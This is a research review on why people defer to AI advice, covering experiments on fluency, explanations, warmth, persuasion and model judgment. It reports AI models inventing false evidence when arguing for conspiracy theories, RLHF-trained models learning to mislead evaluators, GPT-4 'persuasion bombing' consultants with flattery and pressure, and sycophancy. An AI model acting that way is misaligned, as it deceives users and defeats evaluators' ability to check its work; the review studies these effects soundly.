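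In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat that used stored wrong answers from the same model, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

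| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request (812 people) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, frequent reminders of the stakes (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, frequent reminders of the stakes (843 people) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
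| Advice shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically (853 people) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three experiments. Access was randomly assigned, so it eliminated about two-thirds of the correct answers people would have given on their own. We can't call all of this wrongful deference, because participants didn't write down an answer before seeing the advice, and many may have asked the AI before thinking about the question at all.

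The experiment with 812 people also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, participants reported an average confidence of 30 and were right 28% of the time, so they had a fairly good idea of how little they knew. With AI, their average confidence was 76 and they were right 10% of the time. People who declined to answer don't explain the gap in confidence, because even if they had all reported zero, the average among those who answered without AI would be only about 36.

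Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when people see a fluent answer, they feel they need to know less before they reply. But they did not vary how fluent the answers were, and they acknowledge that people may just trust AI, or that having any answer at hand may make committing to one seem less risky. If another group received the same wrong answers in clumsy wording and declined to answer just as rarely, fluency would not be the reason.

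Whether participants behaved unreasonably is also debatable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who followed the advice could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know which model they were consulting. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like these had some reason to expect a correct answer about the colour of a football uniform.

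The results with money at stake suggest that this is only a partial excuse. In the experiment with frequent reminders, participants with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. When the advice appeared automatically, the stakes doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so some people could override advice they had seen, though most still didn't. The figures from the experiment with reminders imply that people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

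### Explanations

A language model can usually produce reasons for whichever answer it has given, which makes its explanations less useful for telling right advice from wrong. A student's record, for example, contains some facts that suggest the student will pass a class and others that suggest the opposite. The reasons for a wrong answer should be weaker, but a reader who sees an explanation for only one answer can't compare it with the explanation for the other.

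Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each participant judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a student had passed a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

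The explanations did not detectably change accuracy. People followed the prediction more often when it came with an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral style. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. These explanations also slowed people's decisions.

More reliance on a fairly good model should have raised accuracy somewhat. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow both its right and wrong predictions 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 4 points (7 gained, 3 lost). Either reliance increased too little to produce a visible gain, or it increased more for wrong predictions. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Laypeople did better in the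 dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, where written explanations made them defer more to both right and wrong predictions but may have slightly improved their ability to tell them apart.

An explanation of a skin photograph can point to a feature that the person can check for in the image, whereas an explanation of a student's chances mostly repeats facts already on the screen. This may be why the two experiments' results differed, although neither experiment tested it. The presence of an explanation is a poor sign that the model is right, because a model can supply one whether or not it is.

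### Length and stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can tell from a model's text whether its answer is right. They showed 301 participants questions with answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants had little specialist knowledge of the subjects, so they had to rely largely on the text.

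Steyvers and colleagues then measured how often people rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give a score of 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored 59% to 60%. The score was 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

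In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones had 34. The briefest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in the short explanations than in the briefest version, and most confident in the long ones. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the briefest version, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers may take length as a sign of knowledge or effort, but a model needs very little computation to produce another 80 words.

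Stated confidence also had a strong effect. People trusted an answer most when the model wrote that it was "sure", less when it was "somewhat sure", and least when it was "not sure". The phrases were uninformative in this experiment, because each question appeared with all three regardless of the model's internal confidence. In the trials where the phrase happened to match that confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence can therefore be a good cue if developers make the wording match the model's probabilities.

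Better judgments of the model did not lead to better final answers, though. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that the model is probably wrong does little to help someone who has no better answer. An expert who disagrees with the model has an alternative, so honest wording should help experts more than it helped these participants. Steyvers and colleagues did not test experts, and they obtained the gain in judgment by selecting trials after the fact, so the effect of honest wording still needs a direct test.

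### A friendly manner

A chatbot's manner can also affect trust when the content stays the same. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 adults use a health assistant that mixed false claims into its answers. According to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век, all participants saw the same prepared dialogue, but the more conversational version added greetings and small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its text letter by letter, as if typing.

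The conversational version of the assistant earned more trust, which Liao and Sundar attribute to its weakening the common belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. Participants reportedly did not come to see the assistant as more accurate or objective. This mechanism differs from fluency, since people trusted the assistant more without thinking that it knew more. The experiment measured trust rather than decisions, and it tested only false claims, so it is unclear how much a friendly manner would have helped people accept true ones.

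Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. For half of the participants, the researchers told the chatbot to be warm and friendly and to use emojis. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Warmth had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy, which is possible because a person can switch from one wrong answer to another. People also seemed to agree more with the warm chatbot when it was right, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The manipulation was fairly mild, since participants found even the neutral chatbot quite warm (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 5.7 for the warm one). The results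 tentatively suggest that warmth makes people defer more to a chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

Users' own attitudes had clearer effects. People who generally trusted chatbots were more often right when the chatbot was right and less often right when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot showed the opposite pattern. But Yazan and colleagues asked about difficulty only after each answer, so some people may have called a question difficult because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

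Knowledge of chatbots was more useful. People who reported more of it did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right. We would expect this if they were better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, though people who know about chatbots may also differ in other ways.

Checking an answer replaces these cues with evidence, but many people don't check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants always checked and others never did. In the health experiment, people who used the assistant's verification function found its false claims less credible. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to use it, exactly half did. A button that did nothing when pressed hardly changed trust, so the difference came from checking rather than from being offered a check.

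### Does it matter who gives the advice?

Research on whether people prefer advice from humans or machines began well before chatbots, and its results seem to conflict. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of a person's, even when the algorithm is more accurate overall, and especially after seeing it make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Which one occurs also depends on the task and on which human the algorithm is compared with.

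The results also depend on whether researchers ask people which adviser they prefer or observe whose advice they follow. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but when people could choose their adviser in advance, most chose the professional. The two advisers' recommendations differed in wording and content, which may have made ChatGPT more persuasive. Seeing how the investments performed along the way weakened the preference for ChatGPT's advice, because the outcomes distracted people from the quality of the recommendations.

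Other evidence points to a preference for humans. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect". It distinguishes people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. The distinction matters here because a doctor who says in a survey that she prefers a colleague's opinion may still act on the model's.

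AI sways people more than older research on advice would suggest. People typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, as Marcoccia and colleagues note. The students in Osaka did this with fellow students' advice but moved much further towards ChatGPT's, which was no more accurate. The label was therefore a poor guide to accuracy in that experiment, though it would be a good one in a field where models have been clearly more accurate than people.

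People can also overlook information about the source that should make them cautious. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants were told that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also influenced people, but significantly less.

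These shifts do not by themselves show that bad advice worked better than good advice, because they depend on how many people would have chosen the better fund unaided. If 60% would have, a 20-point gain means that half of the other 40% yielded to good advice, and a 30-point loss means that half of the 60% yielded to bad advice. The rates are equal, so discrimination would be zero. It would be positive if more than 60% would choose well unaided, and negative if fewer would.

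### Yielding to reasons or to the source

A person who changes their mind after reading advice may have found the reasons convincing or may simply have trusted the adviser. Trust is a good guide only if the adviser is reliable. A person persuaded by the reasons can learn even from an unreliable adviser, but only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday moral dilemmas to try to separate the effect of advice from the effect of its stated source. In one dilemma, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o that favored either the selfish or the generous option and was attributed to either ChatGPT or a human philosopher. The direction of the advice shifted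 people's judgments by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while the stated source made no detectable difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT and, when the advice was generous, more trustworthy.

In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI for help with problems of their own choosing. One group received useful advice. For the other group, the researchers had instructed the AI to be useless, and it told a participant with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33. Both groups then received the same sensible-looking advice about a moral dilemma they had already judged, and it moved them towards its position by about the same amount. After reading it, people who had seen the useless version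 raised their rating of the AI to about zero.

In the third study, the AI gave good reasons for its recommendation, no reasons, or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. This complicates the earlier results, which suggested that people responded to the reasons and ignored the source. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response afresh and defer if the advice seems good enough.

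This would explain a lot of the evidence on cues. A person with this habit rejects advice that looks ridiculous but accepts a plausible mistake, even from an adviser with a bad record. Current models seldom give ridiculous advice, so the habit offers little protection against the errors they do make. But moral dilemmas like these have no agreed right answer, so the studies cannot show how often the habit leads people to a wrong one. People may also pay more attention to a source's record when money or a patient's health is at stake.

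### Pressure from patients and courts

Professionals also have to consider how others will react if they disagree with a model. A patient may arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis, or learn that the hospital's software contradicted the doctor. Landrum et al. (2026) found that people generally see AI health advice as competent and legitimate, but still find licensed clinicians more credible. People who are sceptical of medical authority may view AI advice more favourably. They are presumably the most likely to side with a model when it disagrees with their doctor, and their scepticism has little to do with which of the two is right about their case. Landrum et al. also suggest that the message's design and the audience's attitudes may matter more than the source label alone.

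Legal liability may also push doctors to side with the model. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which mock jurors considered simulated malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI system had flagged the condition, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also found nothing wrong.

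The jurors had a point, because an AI's warning is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen the problem. That evidence is weaker if the system often raises false alarms. A system that flags half of all healthy scans might well have flagged this one even if the bleed was almost invisible. Jurors who received data on the system's error rate ruled against the radiologist less often, and they were right to adjust in that direction.

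Radiologists who want to avoid lawsuits, though, have reason to act on alarms they believe are false. If a radiologist overrules an alarm that turns out to be correct, the case may go before a jury, with the AI's warning as evidence. Nobody sues over an overruled false alarm, because the patient is healthy. The nurse in Sacramento who drew blood because of a sepsis alert she distrusted faced a similar incentive from her hospital's rules.

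A radiologist can act on an AI's alarm without accepting its diagnosis by ordering another scan. This costs money and may frighten the patient, but it can also show who was right. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries that doctors will order too many such tests to protect themselves. He and his colleagues have also found that doctors who have time to double-check AI results could reduce their malpractice risk by doing so.

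In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would give doctors one more reason to defer to a model if it protected those who followed a mistaken model but not those who overruled a model for good reasons and turned out to be wrong.

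## Can a model argue better than it judges?

Whether a persuasive model does harm depends on how often it is right. Suppose a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, only the person is right on 24 and only the model is right on 14. If the person yields to the model in 30% of each kind of disagreement, they end up with 77 correct answers. If they yield in 90%, they end up with 71.

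A model argues better than it judges if it is better at convincing people than at telling right answers from wrong ones. These abilities have no common unit, but we can compare the model with people on each. The clearest case would be a model that persuades better than the experts in a field but judges worse than they do. Showing this requires separate tests of persuasion and judgment. In the persuasion experiments below, researchers told the model which side to take, so its own view of the answer played almost no part.

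### How strong is the arguing?

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

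| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Opinion shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 paid hours of research, same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
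| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the positions that everyone argued for. The coaching tool showed them which of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. They were about 1 point more persuasive with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

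The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI limited to the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

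Thirteen averages are not many, and the experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. But the explanation is plausible, because the AI's ratings fell sharply on the two questions about information, which covered the strength of its arguments and how much people had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much. Even with the limits, tying with coached champions requires arguing very well.

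People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue, falling from 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge to 5.4 points at the 75th.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

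When the researchers followed up with people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring about elections, but it matters less for a doctor who has to decide on a treatment within the hour.

Text conversations between strangers may also favour the AI. A colleague the listener already trusts could do better than these persuaders did. Because policy questions have no agreed right answer, the results can't show whether it is easier to argue for the truth.

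### Does being right help the persuader?

Quiz questions have correct answers, so a quiz can test whether being right helps a persuader. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran one in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions, which included trivia, misleading "illusion" questions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

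Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that instead. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Arguing for the right answer seems to have helped a great deal, but these figures include people who would have given the same answer without any persuasion.

As a rough correction, suppose that people would have answered 70% of the questions correctly on their own. On this assumption, when Claude argued for the right answer, it persuaded 62% of those who would have been wrong, compared with 50% for the human persuaders. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, it persuaded 22% of those who would have been right, compared with 8% for the humans. Claude was more persuasive in both cases by a similar amount, so discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was about 40 points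 with either persuader.

Claude's influence declined during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers learned that Claude was unreliable. They also attribute Claude's success partly to language that expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues found no support for this explanation in newer models, which used fewer emphatic words than their human rivals.

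The quiz takers had some knowledge of their own to draw on, but most people have little for the problem that Greubel and colleagues used in the index fund experiment described earlier. One fund charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other charged a lower management fee on the final value. For any given investment, the same fund always returns more however the market moves, though investors may see a trade-off between the fees.

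Suppose one fund takes £1 from each payment and 5% at the end, while another takes £4 and 1%. Out of a £100 payment, the first leaves 99 × 0.95 = £94.05 and the second leaves 96 × 0.99 = £95.04, before any gains or losses. Market movements change both amounts by the same proportion, so the second fund always leaves more. With a £50 payment, the first fund leaves more, £46.55 against £45.54. An investor can do this calculation quickly, but has to know that it is the right one to do.

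The chatbot, built on GPT-5 mini, shifted choices by 23.6 percentage points towards the better fund and by 29.3 points towards the worse one. If people would have done no better than chance without advice, then bad advice swayed them more than good advice did. The chatbot's advantage over human advisers was also larger when it promoted the worse fund (13.6 points) than the better one (9.9 points). Its advantage was smaller against professional financial advisers, but it remained.

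*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 3,996 Americans who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Each person rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model that argued either for or against it.

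| Model | Change in belief, arguing against the theory | Change in belief, arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was on average about as persuasive when it argued for a theory as when it argued against it. People even thought its arguments for the theory were stronger and gave them more new information. The truth still had some advantages. The unrestricted model moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing against a theory also strongly changed what people said they would post on social media, while arguing for it had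 little effect. People may take more care when their reputation is at stake, which would help professionals who have to sign their decisions.

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory at all. In many of these, it started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of what it had been without the instruction. It no longer needed to invent much because it could pick suggestive facts and leave out their context, which checking each claim separately would not expose.

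GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, even though it and the three other models had explicit permission to invent evidence. When the researchers told it to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 80% for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

Truth helped in the quiz, where people knew some of the answers, and when the model had to stick to accurate claims. It didn't help on average when people were unsure and the model could say anything. This suggests that the advantage of truth depends on checking the argument against either the listener's knowledge or the model's.

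However, the model's knowledge protects only against deliberate deception. GPT-4o could follow the instruction to be accurate because it could identify which claims about chemtrails or the moon landing were false. If a model wrongly rates a diagnosis as correct, the same instruction won't stop it from arguing for that diagnosis. In most disagreements at work, nobody has told the model to mislead, so what matters is whether it judges the case correctly.

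### How training can open the gap

Developers commonly train language models on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers or choose between pairs of them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

Raters approve of answers that look right to them. If *c* is the share of answers that are right, *p* the share of right answers that raters approve and *q* the share of wrong answers they approve, then:

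approval = *c*·*p* + (1 − *c*)·*q*

Training can increase approval by making more answers right, which raises *c*, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises *q*. Suppose half the answers are right, and raters approve 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so overall approval is 55%. If the model makes its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 67.5%. To get the same gain by being right more often, it would have to go from 50% to about 92% correct. Training rewards approval however the model gains it, so it will tend to produce whichever change is easier.

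In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten to judge each program. The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of their answers more often.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments by evaluators | Approval of wrong answers |
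|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than a coin toss. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests evaluators wrote.

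The experiment became a standard reference, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in its code. During training, the model received only about the first tenth of a typical story, which in about 87% of cases was not enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

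They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only the setting with general preferences and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut off, though they did not test how much this mattered.

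The correction removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it doesn't refute the mechanism. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on user approval has misled people in deployed systems. Together, the two results show when the gap is likely to appear. A model can easily win approval by being right if it can find the correct answer and the rater can recognise it. If neither has the necessary information, training can only improve the argument. The original experiment created this second situation by mistake, but it may also arise when a rater has three minutes to judge a complicated medical or scientific answer.

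Training a model specifically to persuade has a better-documented drawback. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The language model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one it scored as most persuasive.

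This selection made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies differed less from one another. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point.

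The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them systematically less accurate. A model that makes many more claims per conversation probably runs out of well-supported ones. Nothing in these methods rewards falsehood, but a reward model that predicts only changes of mind doesn't screen out weak claims either.

Choosing among 12 replies made the small Llama model 50% more persuasive without improving its judgment, because the selection added no information to the language model. Larger models were also more persuasive, by an estimated 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power used in training. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, so developers' choices seem to matter more than size. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories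 suggests that developers can also train models to be less persuasive.

### How well do models judge?

Tests of judgment are hardest to build for questions whose correct answers are difficult to establish. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments the researchers were confident about and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

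The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both are among the best models at general agentic work. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could explain their results.

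With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may be no better than a coin toss or fairly close to the researchers. Its score also depended on whether the two proposals answered the same research question. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs that answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question when both answer the same one.

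The correct answers in TASTE are researchers' opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Discussion and the removal of less confident judgments raised this to 68%. That comparison was between people who had taken part in separate discussions, so they hadn't simply persuaded each other. The discussions probably brought out something real about the proposals, such as a detail that one reader had missed.

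Other tests of research judgment have similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area through 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the area's 2026 papers. The agents fell well short of the human community. They could find the directions that researchers were working on but were worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. This comparison measures agreement with what people chose to do, so an excellent idea that nobody had thought of would count as a failure.

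The way someone asks for a judgment can matter as much as the model's ability. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, Llama 3.3, approved every proposal that experts considered sound, but also 94.6% of the weak ones. A more aggressive prompt lowered its approval rate to 74.4% for sound proposals and 44.4% for weak ones, widening the gap from about 5 points to 30. A person who simply asks such a model whether a plan is sound would nearly always hear that it is.

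The findings on research proposals don't generalise to every field. In mathematics, where a solution can be checked step by step, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and contributions to long-standing open questions. GPT-4 alone also scored well above the physicians in the 2024 trial of diagnosis from written cases. When a model judges better than the expert it disagrees with, its persuasiveness mostly does good, unless someone instructs it to argue for the wrong answer, as in the experiment with neurocritical care physicians.

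Even in research, the evidence is mixed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses of "experimental research taste" according to which AI now directs its own research better than a human expert baseline. Directing research is a different task from choosing between written proposals, so a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

A model's judgment can also be strong on one part of a piece of work and weak on another. Hall and Myers compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to choose better questions. A researcher working with such a model therefore has more reason to defer to it on how to run a study than on whether to run it, even though it can argue fluently about both.

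## What happens when the person argues back?

A person who doubts a model's answer can object and see how the model reacts. The reaction may not help the person decide whom to believe, because a model may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

### Models that dig in

Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues studied how management consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check GPT-4's work. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and had to recommend one for investment. The researchers logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all, and categorised the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

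The researchers describe an escalation in three stages. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 restated it more forcefully and added many supporting statistics. If the consultant persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further objections, GPT-4 used a wider range of tactics, including claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then noted that the consultant had not provided any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

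Accounts of the study differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, as does *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, a newsletter from Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output. The newsletter also reports 132 attempts at validation. Probably 244 consultants used GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its answers. If so, those 72 averaged fewer than two attempts each, and at most 30 of them could have made three or more. The third stage would then be based on fairly few conversations, unless a single attempt could include several objections.

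The reported findings describe what GPT-4 wrote but don't include how many consultants changed their minds. Randazzo says that people are persuaded or worn down into accepting the output. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says more cautiously that the unrequested data "could" convince users to override their own judgment. That is plausible given how well models persuade, but showing it would require comparing the consultants' decisions before and after each exchange.

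Downes (2026) objects that the researchers studied OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 was sometimes defending a reasonable position. Walsh writes that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong. We would still need to know how often GPT-4 held firm when it was right and when it was wrong.

### Models that give in

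Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with their stated beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Training on human approval can produce it if raters like answers that agree with them. A sycophantic model is of little use to someone who wants to find out whether they are wrong, even though it seems easy to work with.

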